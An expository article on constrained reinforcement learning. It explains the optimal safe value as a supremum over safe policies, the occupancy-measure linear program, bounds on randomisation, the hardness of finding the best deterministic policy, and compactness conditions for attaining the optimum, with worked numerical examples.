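# Optimal safe value functions in constrained reinforcement learning: the supremum over safe policies and whether it is attained

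## What is the optimal safe value, and why is it a supremum?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds safety conditions, such as keeping a robot out of certain rooms or getting an electric van to the depot before its battery runs out. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models as uses. People in operations research have also long used the mathematics for queues, inventories and investment.

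The optimal safe value is the highest expected total reward that an agent can get, or get arbitrarily close to, while meeting the safety conditions. It is defined as a supremum (a least upper bound) because a best safe policy may not exist, and whether one does has to be proved case by case.

### Decisions, policies and return

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. At each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\mu$, which may put all its weight on one state.

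A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general form, as set out by Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, it maps every finite history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. Restricting what the rule may look at gives smaller and smaller classes:

- History-dependent policies may use everything that has happened so far.
- Markov policies may use only the current state and the time.
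- Stationary policies may use only the current state, though they may still randomise.
- Stationary deterministic policies fix one action for each state. There are only $|A|^{|S|}$ of them.

Each class contains the next. The smaller classes are appealing in practice because a rule that depends on the whole past is hard to store and, as Grand-Clément points out, a randomised medical treatment plan is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out.

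To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted return,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, no return exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so every policy has a finite return.

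The ordinary optimal value of a state $s$, with no constraints, is $v^*(s) = \sup_\pi v^\pi(s)$, where $v^\pi(s)$ is the return of $\pi$ started from $s$. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, defines $v^*$ in this way before anyone knows whether an optimal policy exists, and then proves that in a finite MDP one does. The function $v^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation

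$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s') \Big\},$$

and any policy that picks a maximising action in each state achieves $v^*$ from every state at once. So in the unconstrained finite case the supremum is always a maximum, a stationary deterministic policy reaches it, and most people can safely forget the distinction. With constraints they can't.

### The safe policy class and its value

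A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more safety conditions. The standard condition uses a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ for each state and action, and a budget $d$. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted cost, the same formula as $J_r$ with $c$ in place of $r$. A policy is safe (the literature also says "feasible") if $J_c(\pi) \le d$. Other conditions fit the same mould: Wachi and colleagues write a generic constraint as $f(\pi) \le 0$ and let $f$ vary. Given a class of policies $\Pi$, the safe policies in it and the optimal safe value are

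$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \{\pi \in \Pi : f(\pi) \le 0\}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J_r(\pi).$$

$V_{\text{safe}}$ depends on the constraint, the starting distribution $\mu$ and the class $\Pi$, although the notation doesn't show this. A claim about "the" optimal safe value is incomplete until all three are fixed. Much of the older literature minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, so its optimal value is an infimum, as in *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes* (2013). Multiplying by $-1$ converts between the two.

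If no policy in $\Pi$ is safe, the supremum is over the empty set, so $V_{\text{safe}} = -\infty$ by convention. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, relies on the value exceeding $-\infty$ if and only if the problem has a safe policy. That equivalence needs bounded rewards. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, let rewards be unbounded below, so a safe policy can have return $-\infty$, and they have to assume separately that some safe policy has a return above $-\infty$.

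### A one-state example

A minimal example has one state, discount $\gamma = 0.9$ and two actions. "Fast" gives reward 1 and cost 1, and "slow" gives reward 0 and cost 0. A policy is safe if its expected discounted cost is at most 5.

Without the constraint, the agent always goes fast and collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The cost is also 10, which exceeds the limit of 5, so this policy is unsafe. Reward and cost are equal at every step, whatever the agent does, so $J_r(\pi) = J_c(\pi)$ for every policy, and no safe policy can return more than 5. Choosing fast with probability $\tfrac12$ at each step gives a return and a cost of $\tfrac12 \times 10 = 5$. The optimal safe value is therefore 5, and a stationary randomised policy achieves it.

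This policy uses the whole budget. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this is true of every optimal safe policy in a finite discounted problem if every unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget. If a safe policy left some of the budget unused, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimum would raise its return and still keep it within budget.

### Supremum, maximum and near-optimal policies

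A maximum is a supremum that belongs to the set. The numbers below 5 have supremum 5 but no maximum, unless 5 itself is included. The same happens in the one-state example if the constraint changes from "at most 5" to "less than 5". Choosing fast with probability 0.49 returns 4.9, and choosing it with probability 0.499 returns 4.99. Safe policies can get arbitrarily close to 5 but never return it, so the optimal safe value is still 5 but no safe policy attains it. Strict inequalities do occur in practice, for example in a constraint on the variance of the return recorded by Wachi and colleagues. In the one-state example, allowing equality restores the maximum. Other failures come from the set of policies itself and are harder to fix.

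The optimal safe value can exist even when no safe policy attains it. In a cost-minimising setting, *Sufficiency of stationary policies for constrained continuous-time Markov decision processes* (Zhang, 2014) defines the value separately from an optimal policy, which is a feasible policy whose cost equals the infimum over all feasible policies. Much of the applied literature instead writes "arg max" over the safe policies, which presumes that a maximum exists. This presumption is sometimes harmless. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimal safe policy as an arg max, but its problem has finitely many states, actions and steps, and its policies fix one action for each state and step. There are therefore finitely many policies, so a maximum exists whenever at least one of them is safe.

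If $V_{\text{safe}}$ is finite, a near-optimal safe policy always exists, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some safe policy returns at least $V_{\text{safe}} - \varepsilon$. Otherwise $V_{\text{safe}} - \varepsilon$ would be an upper bound on the safe returns, smaller than the least upper bound. In the original example, choosing fast with probability 0.49 is safe and within 0.1 of optimal. Choosing fast with probability 0.51 returns 5.1, which is more than the optimal safe value, but its cost is also 5.1, so the policy is unsafe and doesn't count. A near-optimal policy is enough for most engineering purposes, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states its main guarantee in this form. However, each $\varepsilon$ may need a different policy, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks these policies may not converge to a safe policy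 that attains $V_{\text{safe}}$.

### How the value moves with the budget and the policy class

If one set of numbers contains another, its supremum is at least as large. Safe policies are a subset of all policies, so the safe value never exceeds the unconstrained value. Raising the budget keeps every safe policy safe and may admit new ones, so the safe value cannot fall. Allowing more kinds of policy has the same effect, while adding a constraint cannot raise the value. With the convention $\sup \emptyset = -\infty$, these statements also hold when no policy is safe.

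For the one-state example the values are:

| Policies allowed | $d=-1$ | $d=0$ | $d=5$ | $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | $-\infty$ | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stationary | $-\infty$ | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stationary deterministic | $-\infty$ | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The values in the last row jump because the agent has only two deterministic, time-independent policies, always fast and always slow, and always fast is unsafe until the budget $d$ reaches 10. At $d=5$, the agent therefore earns no reward unless it can use randomised or time-dependent policies.

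The two ends of the budget scale are familiar problems. As Oh and colleagues remark, an infinite budget gives back the ordinary MDP, while a zero budget means that costly events must never happen at all. (Costs are non-negative, so an expected cost of zero forces the cost to be zero with probability one.)

Enlarging a class of policies never lowers its optimal safe value, but the larger class may have no safe policy that attains it. This can happen only if the larger class is infinite, because a finite class with at least one safe policy always has a best safe policy.

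### Kinds of constraint

Expected discounted cost is one condition among several in common use. With $F$ for a set of failure states and $\delta$ for a tolerated probability, the main ones are:

- Expected discounted cost: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$.
- Long-run average cost: $\limsup_{T\to\infty} \tfrac1T\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t<T} c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$.
- Almost-sure cost: $\Pr\big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\big) = 1$.
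- Probability of reaching a set: $\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$, or equally a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of avoiding it forever.
- Worst cost on a trajectory: $\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le d \text{ for every } t\big) = 1$.

McMahan studies a variant with "anytime" constraints, which require the total cost so far to stay within budget at every moment. This matters when costs can be negative, because a policy can then exceed the budget partway through and still end within it.

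A constraint on the average can give the same optimal return as a constraint on every trajectory, yet allow some trajectories to exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent may go left repeatedly, earning one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage each time, and finishes by going right. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability $\tfrac56$ at each turn. Both policies have an expected return of 5, but the randomised policy has a $(5/6)^6$ chance, about one in three, of doing six or more units of damage.

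The probability of entering $F$ at least once is never more than the expected number of steps spent there, so a bound on expected visits also bounds the probability, as Wachi and colleagues show. The converse fails because an agent that enters $F$ with probability 0.01 and then stays for a thousand steps has an expected ten visits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about constraints on expected discounted cost, which can be set up to imply a probability constraint but are not equivalent to one. Replacing a probability constraint with a stricter one on expected visits is therefore safe, but it shrinks the class of safe policies, so the computed value may be too low.

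### Four questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a constrained problem "has a solution" may mean any of these:

1. Is any policy safe?
2. Does some safe policy attain the supremum?
3. Does a stationary policy attain it?
4. Does one policy attain it from every starting state?

Whether a safe policy exists depends on which policies are allowed. With a single expected-cost constraint and all policies available, we can check by solving an ordinary MDP for the lowest achievable expected cost and comparing it with the budget. With a second constraint, a safe policy may exist even though no stationary deterministic policy is safe. Suppose the one-state example required the cost to be at least 4 as well as at most 5. Choosing fast with probability 0.45 is safe, but the two stationary deterministic policies cost 0 and 10, so neither is safe. In general, deciding whether a safe stationary deterministic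 policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves this with an agent that moves along the edges of a graph with $N$ vertices and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen vertex. A stationary deterministic policy returns exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it comes back to that vertex every $N$ steps, having visited every other vertex once on the way. Two constraints can force the return to equal that number, so checking whether a safe policy exists would also decide whether the graph has such a tour, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

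If at least one policy is safe, a finite discounted problem with expected-cost constraints has an optimal safe policy. Feinberg and colleagues extend this result to infinite state spaces under compactness and continuity conditions. Without such conditions, there may be no safe policy that attains the supremum.

Under expected discounted cost, an optimal safe policy can be stationary, so it does not need to remember past states or actions, though it may need to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with $M$ constraints, an optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. The one-state example fits this bound, with one constraint and one extra action.

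If the constraint in that example instead requires the cost to be at most 5 almost surely, the only safe stationary policy is to always go slow, which has value 0. A stationary policy that goes fast with any probability $p > 0$ goes fast on all of the first seven steps with probability $p^7$, and those steps alone cost about 5.22. A policy that depends on time can still achieve a return of 5. It goes fast for the first six steps, using 4.68559 of the budget, waits until a fast step costs less than the remaining budget (at $t = 11$), goes fast once more, and continues in the same way. The remaining budget shrinks to zero, so the total cost and the return are both exactly 5. The supremum over all policies is therefore 5 under both constraints, but a stationary policy attains it only under the expected-cost constraint.

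*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also gives a two-state example in which the best policy in one state depends on how likely the agent was to start there. Let $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first step counts. In state L the agent may stay, for reward 0 and safety score 0, or move to state R, for reward 1 and safety score $-1$. In R it can only stay, with reward 1 and safety score $+1$. The expected safety score must be at least 0. An agent that always starts in L has to stay, and its return is 0. If it starts in L with probability 0.75 and in R otherwise, the positive scores from R can offset some negative scores from L, so the best policy stays in L with probability $\tfrac23$ and has return 0.5. If the probability of starting in L is 0.6, the best policy stays there with probability only $\tfrac13$.

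In an unconstrained MDP, as Grand-Clément notes, a policy that is optimal for a starting distribution covering all states is optimal from each of them. In the two-state problem, by contrast, the policy that is optimal for the 0.75 start is not even safe from L alone. The safe value of a random start can also differ from the average of the safe values of its states. The safe value is 0 from L and 1 from R, which average to 0.25 under the 0.75 start, but the true value for that start is 0.5. This happens because the starting states share the budget, which is also why the ordinary Bellman equation fails.

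Most work on expected-cost constraints therefore fixes one starting state or distribution. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) instead requires safety from every state. When the constraint is to avoid a failure set with probability one, there is no budget to share, and the guarantee of Oh and colleagues holds for a single near-optimal policy at every viable state, meaning one from which failure can be avoided forever.

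## Why does a finite discounted problem have an optimal safe policy?

Some safe policy attains the optimal safe value if there are finitely many states and actions, the constraints limit expected discounted costs, and at least one policy is safe. The proof replaces each policy, which may consist of infinitely many rules, with a finite list of numbers that determines its return and cost. Finding the best safe policy then becomes a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

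### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t) = (s,a)\}\,\gamma^t\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The agent is in one state and takes one action at each step, so the entries sum to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Some papers, such as *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), multiply each entry by $1-\gamma$ so that the sum is 1.

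Weighting each entry by its reward or cost gives

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x_\pi(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, x_\pi(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $x_\pi$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return for every reward function, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*.

The return is usually not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent in state A can stay there or leave for good, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. If it stays with probability $p$ at each step, it spends $1/(1-0.9p)$ discounted steps in A, which is 1 for $p=0$, about 1.82 for $p=\tfrac12$ and 10 for $p=1$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes policy optimisation as non-convex in the policy's parameters but a linear program in occupancy measures.

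Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries have to satisfy one flow equation for each state $s$:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a').$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s$. Each visit either happens at the start, with probability $\mu(s)$, or comes one step after a visit to some state $s'$ and is therefore discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$. The equation holds even for policies that use the whole history, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent chose that action.

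### From a measure back to a policy

The converse also holds: every non-negative solution $x$ of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To find the policy, write $x(s) = \sum_a x(s,a)$ and normalise in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{x(s)} \quad \text{if } x(s) > 0.$$

If $x(s) = 0$, the agent never reaches $s$, so the choice of action there is arbitrary, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

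It remains to check that this policy really has occupancy measure $x$. Substituting $x(s',a') = x(s')\,\pi(a' \mid s')$ into the flow equations gives

$$x(s) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s \mid s')\, x(s'),$$

where $P_\pi(s \mid s')$ is the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ under $\pi$. The true visit frequencies of $\pi$ satisfy the same equations. If there were two solutions, their difference $z$ would satisfy $z = \gamma P_\pi z$. Applying $P_\pi$ cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and multiplying by $\gamma < 1$ shrinks it, so $z$ must be zero. The two sets of frequencies are therefore equal.

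History-dependent policies therefore do no better than stationary ones. Any history-dependent policy has an occupancy measure, and normalising that measure gives a stationary policy with the same return and expected costs. Feinberg and colleagues use the same fact in infinite state spaces.

### Why a maximum exists

With $M$ constraints, the whole problem is now

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations,} \quad \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_i \ \ (i = 1,\dots,M), \quad x \ge 0.$$

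The set of allowed $x$ has three properties:

- It is non-empty, because the occupancy measure of any safe policy belongs to it.
- It is bounded, because summing the flow equations over all states gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no entry can exceed the total.
- It is closed, because it consists of the points that satisfy finitely many linear equations and "at most" inequalities.

Such a set is a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. A continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions has a maximum, so some $x^*$ attains the optimal value. Normalising $x^*$ gives a stationary safe policy whose return equals the supremum of the returns of all safe policies, including those that use the whole history.

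If the limits are strict, with "less than $d_i$" in place of "at most $d_i$", the set need not be closed, which is why the one-state example had no best policy. Finiteness matters because closed and bounded sets in infinitely many dimensions need not be compact, so problems with infinite state or action spaces need further conditions to guarantee an optimal safe policy.

The proof also leads to a practical method, because standard solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions gives a linear program with 10,000 variables.

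### The one-state example as a linear program

In the one-state example, let $x_F$ and $x_S$ be the discounted frequencies of fast and slow. The single flow equation is $x_F + x_S = 1 + 0.9\,(x_F + x_S)$, so the two frequencies sum to 10. The program is

$$\max\ x_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_F + x_S = 10, \quad x_F \le 5, \quad x_F, x_S \ge 0.$$

The safe measures form a line segment from $(0,10)$ to $(5,5)$, and the maximum is at $(5,5)$. Normalising this point gives the optimal stationary policy, which chooses each action with probability $1/2$.

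Several other policies have the occupancy measure $(5,5)$ and are therefore also optimal. Their actual costs on a single trajectory differ a good deal:

| Policy | Expected return | Total discounted cost on one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every step | 5 | between 0 and 10, standard deviation about 1.15 |
| One fair coin at the start, then always fast or always slow | 5 | 0 or 10 |
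| Fast for six steps, a biased coin at the seventh, then always slow | 5 | 4.69 or 5.22 |
| A fixed timetable of fast and slow steps | 5 | exactly 5 |

As before, the best stationary deterministic policy is to always choose "slow". The biased coin in the fourth row lands on "fast" with probability about 0.59, which on average uses the remaining 0.31 of the budget.

The timetable is the deterministic policy described earlier, which goes fast whenever the remaining budget covers the cost. It uses the whole budget because $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$, which means the cost of one fast step, $\gamma^t$, is at most the total cost of going fast at every later step, $\gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$. So whenever the agent has to wait, it can still use up the remaining budget later.

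With a smaller discount factor, varying the actions over time can fail to match randomising. Let $\gamma = 0.4$, so that always going fast costs $\tfrac53$, and let the budget be half of that, $\tfrac56$. The fair coin still uses the whole budget and returns about 0.83. A deterministic agent can't go fast at the first step, because that costs 1 and exceeds the budget. Its best option is to go slow once and then fast forever, which returns about 0.67.

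### Constraints that occupancy measures cannot express

The proof works because a policy's expected return and expected cost depend only on its occupancy measure. The table shows that the occupancy measure doesn't determine the cost of a single trajectory, so an almost-sure constraint needs a different argument.

The proof may also not cover a limit on expected cost that applies partway through a run. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every possible history. In their example, the agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$. There, action $b$ gives reward 1 and cost 1, while action $a$ gives neither. The expected future cost must be 0 from $s_1$ but may be as high as 1 from $s_2$ or $s_3$. A stationary policy has to behave the same way in $s_3$ wherever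 the agent started, so it can never choose $b$, and its return is 0. An agent that remembers its starting state can choose $b$ only after $s_2$, for a return of $\gamma/2$. Normalising this policy's occupancy measure would give a stationary policy that chooses $a$ and $b$ with equal probability in $s_3$, which breaks the limit at $s_1$.

Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard under their constraint. However, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a near-optimal history-dependent policy, which may exceed each limit by a small chosen amount.

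The proof also assumes that rewards and costs have the same discount factor, because it uses a single measure for both. Suppose the one-state example kept $\gamma = 0.9$ for rewards but used 0.5 for costs, with a budget of 1. Always going fast would have a cost of 2, so the best stationary policy would choose fast or slow with equal probability at each step, for a return of 5. Going slow once and then fast forever also has a cost of $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$, but its return is 9. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* studies problems with several discount factors and shows that the number of constraints still limits the amount of randomisation.

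### How much randomisation an optimal policy needs

In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), Feinberg and Shwartz proved the earlier bound of at most $M$ extra actions for $M$ constraints when there are countably many states. With 1,000 states and three constraints, for example, the agent needs to randomise in at most three states. For finitely many states, the bound follows from the geometry of the linear program.

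A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at an extreme point, or vertex, which is a point that doesn't lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. It is therefore enough to show that a vertex has few positive entries. Suppose $x$ satisfies all the constraints, visits $k$ states and has $N$ positive entries. Consider changing these entries by small amounts $y(s,a)$ that leave the flow equations true and all $M$ costs the same. This puts $k + M$ linear conditions on $N$ unknowns. (The flow equations for unvisited states hold automatically, because none of the actions in use leads to those states.)

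If $N > k + M$, there are more unknowns than conditions, so some non-zero $y$ satisfies all of them. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, both $x + \varepsilon y$ and $x - \varepsilon y$ are allowed, and $x$ lies halfway between them, so it isn't a vertex. Every vertex therefore has $N \le k + M$. Each of the $k$ visited states needs at least one action, so at most $M$ actions are extra.

Only constraints whose budget is fully used count towards $M$, because a small change cannot violate a constraint with unused budget. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) makes a similar refinement for long-run averages.

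With no constraints, $M = 0$ and every vertex comes from a deterministic policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also proves the converse, that every deterministic policy gives a vertex. If a deterministic policy's measure were a weighted average of two others, both would have to come from policies that take the same actions as it does in every state the agent reaches, so both would equal the original measure. Adding a budget cuts off part of the polytope and can create new vertices along the cut. In the one-state example, the original vertices are $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, and the budget creates $(5,5)$ between them.

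The bound limits how many actions randomisation adds, but not how often the agent randomises. The fair coin adds only one action, but the agent tosses it at every step forever. Feinberg and Shwartz also prove that some optimal policy randomises only during an initial period, adding at most $M$ actions, and is stationary and deterministic afterwards. The policy in the table that tosses a biased coin at the seventh step has this form.

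### Splitting a randomised policy into deterministic ones

An agent can also randomise just once, at the start, by picking a deterministic policy at random and following it forever. The occupancy measures form a polytope whose vertices are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so for every policy, some such mixture has the same occupancy measure.

The mixing probabilities are usually different from the action probabilities. To split a stationary policy $\sigma$ at a single state $y$, let $\sigma_a$ be the policy that always takes action $a$ in $y$ and otherwise follows $\sigma$. Denardo and colleagues show that if $\sigma$ visits $y$, the weight on $\sigma_a$ must be

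$$w(a) = \frac{x_\sigma(y,a)}{x_{\sigma_a}(y)}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ flips a fair coin in A to decide whether to stay or leave. Its expected discounted number of stays is $\tfrac{10}{11}$, and its expected discounted number of departures is the same. Always staying gives 10 discounted visits to A, and leaving at once gives 1. To match $\sigma$, a mixture of these two policies therefore puts weight $\tfrac{1}{11}$ on always staying and $\tfrac{10}{11}$ on leaving at once. The weight on always staying is small because that policy spends so much longer in A.

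If $\sigma$ randomises in several states, Denardo and colleagues split it by removing one deterministic policy at a time:

1. Pick a deterministic policy $\phi$ that uses only actions that $\sigma$ uses.
2. Give $\phi$ the largest weight $\alpha$ for which subtracting $\alpha x_\phi$ from the occupancy measure leaves no negative entry.
3. At least one entry is now zero. Drop that action, switch $\phi$ to another remaining action in that state, and repeat.

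Each round uses up the remaining frequency of at least one action, so a policy with $m$ extra actions splits into at most $m+1$ deterministic policies. In the one-state example, the fast action's frequency runs out when always fast has weight $5/10 = \tfrac12$, and always slow gets the other $\tfrac12$.

Denardo and colleagues also show how to order the policies so that each differs from the next in only one state, although some may then need weight zero. In their example, there are two states that the agent never leaves, and the original policy flips a fair coin in each to choose between two actions. Two policies that choose opposite actions in both states, with weight $\tfrac12$ each, reproduce the occupancy measure. To get from one to the other by changing one state at a time, the list needs a third policy, which has weight zero.

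Combined with the bound on randomisation, this means that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal mixture of at most $M+1$ deterministic policies, some of which may be unsafe. If all of these policies were safe, the one with the highest return would do at least as well as the mixture, and mixing would be unnecessary. So whenever randomisation raises the value above what safe stationary deterministic policies can achieve, the mixture includes a policy that exceeds some budget. For example, if an operator assigns half the vehicles in a fleet to "always fast" and half to "always slow", the fleet meets the limit on average, but half of the vehicles incur twice the allowed cost.

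### The best deterministic policy is hard to find

Among stationary deterministic policies, a best safe one exists whenever any is safe, because there are only finitely many. Checking them all is impractical, since two actions in each of 100 states already allow about $10^{30}$ policies. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best safe one is NP-hard, using Hamiltonian cycles as the earlier hardness result did. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* describes how each cycle corresponds to a particular extreme point of a polytope of occupancy measures, and the difficulty lies in finding one of these points among all the others.

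A small example shows why the linear program doesn't help. Let $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step counts, and let the agent start in one of three states with equal probability. In each state it can accept or decline a different job. Job 1 gives reward 27 and cost 18, job 2 gives reward 18 and cost 15, and job 3 gives reward 15 and cost 15. Since each job comes up a third of the time, accepting jobs 1, 2 and 3 adds 9, 6 and 5 to the expected return and 6, 5 and 5 to the expected cost. The budget for expected cost is 10.

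If the agent may randomise, it should accept the jobs with the most reward per unit of cost until the budget runs out. It always accepts job 1 and accepts job 2 with probability 0.8, for a return of $9 + 4.8 = 13.8$. It randomises in only one state, in line with the bound. The best deterministic policy accepts jobs 2 and 3 and declines job 1, for a return of 11. Rounding the randomised policy down to a safe deterministic one leaves only job 1, for a return of 9.

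With many jobs, choosing the best deterministic policy is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, which is NP-hard even with that single constraint. Memory doesn't help, since the agent makes only one decision that matters.

Approximation is easier. For problems with a finite number of steps and a single expected-cost constraint, McMahan gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal deterministic policy, which may use the history, in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm computes the lowest cost at which a deterministic policy can reach each target return, then picks the highest target whose cost is within the budget. It rounds the targets to limit how many it must consider.

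### The value as a function of the budget

For a single constraint, each policy corresponds to a point with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. Mixtures of deterministic policies reproduce every occupancy measure, so these points fill a polygon (or, in simple cases, a line segment) whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The optimal safe value for budget $d$ is the highest return among the points with cost at most $d$.

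This value is a nondecreasing, concave, piecewise linear function of $d$. In the one-state example it equals $d$ up to a budget of 10 and then stays at 10. In the three-job example it rises with slope 1.5 until the budget is enough to always do job 1, then with slope 1.2 until it is enough to always do job 2 as well, then with slope 1 until it levels off at a budget of 16. These slopes are Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the value rises per unit of extra budget.

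| Budget $d$ | 0 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 0 | 7.5 | 9 | 13.8 | 15 | 20 |
| Stationary deterministic policies | 0 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 20 |

The two rows agree at budgets 0, 6, 11 and 16, where a deterministic policy lies at a corner of the polygon. Between these budgets, the best deterministic return stays constant until the budget allows a better policy, and then it jumps. The value over all policies has no such jumps once the budget is large enough for a safe policy to exist, so a small error in setting the budget causes only a small error in the value.

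With several constraints, the value is concave and piecewise linear in the budgets jointly. This follows from Schechter's general result on how the optimal value of a linear program changes with the right-hand sides of its constraints.

Concavity means that each extra unit of budget adds no more value than the one before. In *Budget Allocation Using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Boutilier and Lu (2016) use this property to divide a shared budget among many independent decision problems. They test the method on online advertising, where a greedy algorithm can allocate the money efficiently.

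The starting distribution $\mu$ also appears on the right-hand side of the program's flow equations, and Tercan and Ozay show that the value is concave in $\mu$ too. The safe value of a random start is therefore at least the average of the safe values of its possible starting states, as in the earlier two-state example.

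## When is the supremum attained in general, and how can it fail?

The linear program of the last section requires finitely many states and actions, and constraints on expected discounted costs. Continuous states, almost-sure constraints and constraints on the probability of ever reaching a set require a more general proof, which uses convergent sequences of policies. Some sequence of safe policies has returns that approach $V_{\text{safe}}$. If these policies converge to a safe policy, and the return doesn't drop at the limit, then the limit policy attains $V_{\text{safe}}$. So if no safe policy attains the supremum, at least one of these conditions fails.

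### The compactness argument

A policy $\pi$, together with the starting distribution and the transition probabilities, determines a probability distribution $P^\pi$ over infinite trajectories $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. With finitely many states and actions, the distributions $P^{\pi_n}$ of a sequence of policies $\pi_n$ converge to $P^\pi$ if the probability of every finite initial segment of a trajectory converges to its probability under $P^\pi$. In continuous spaces, the usual notion is weak convergence, meaning that the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the trajectory converges to its expected value under $P^\pi$.

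The argument has three premises:

- **Compactness:** every sequence of trajectory distributions that policies induce has a subsequence converging to a distribution that some policy also induces.
- **Upper semicontinuity of the return:** if $P^{\pi_n}$ converges to $P^\pi$, then $J_r(\pi) \ge \limsup_n J_r(\pi_n)$. The return may jump up at the limit but not down.
- **A closed, non-empty safe set:** at least one policy is safe, and whenever safe policies converge, their limit is safe.

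Take safe policies $\pi_n$ whose returns converge to $V_{\text{safe}}$. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some policy $\pi$, which is safe because the safe set is closed. By upper semicontinuity, $J_r(\pi) \ge V_{\text{safe}}$. No safe policy can return more than $V_{\text{safe}}$, so $\pi$ attains it.

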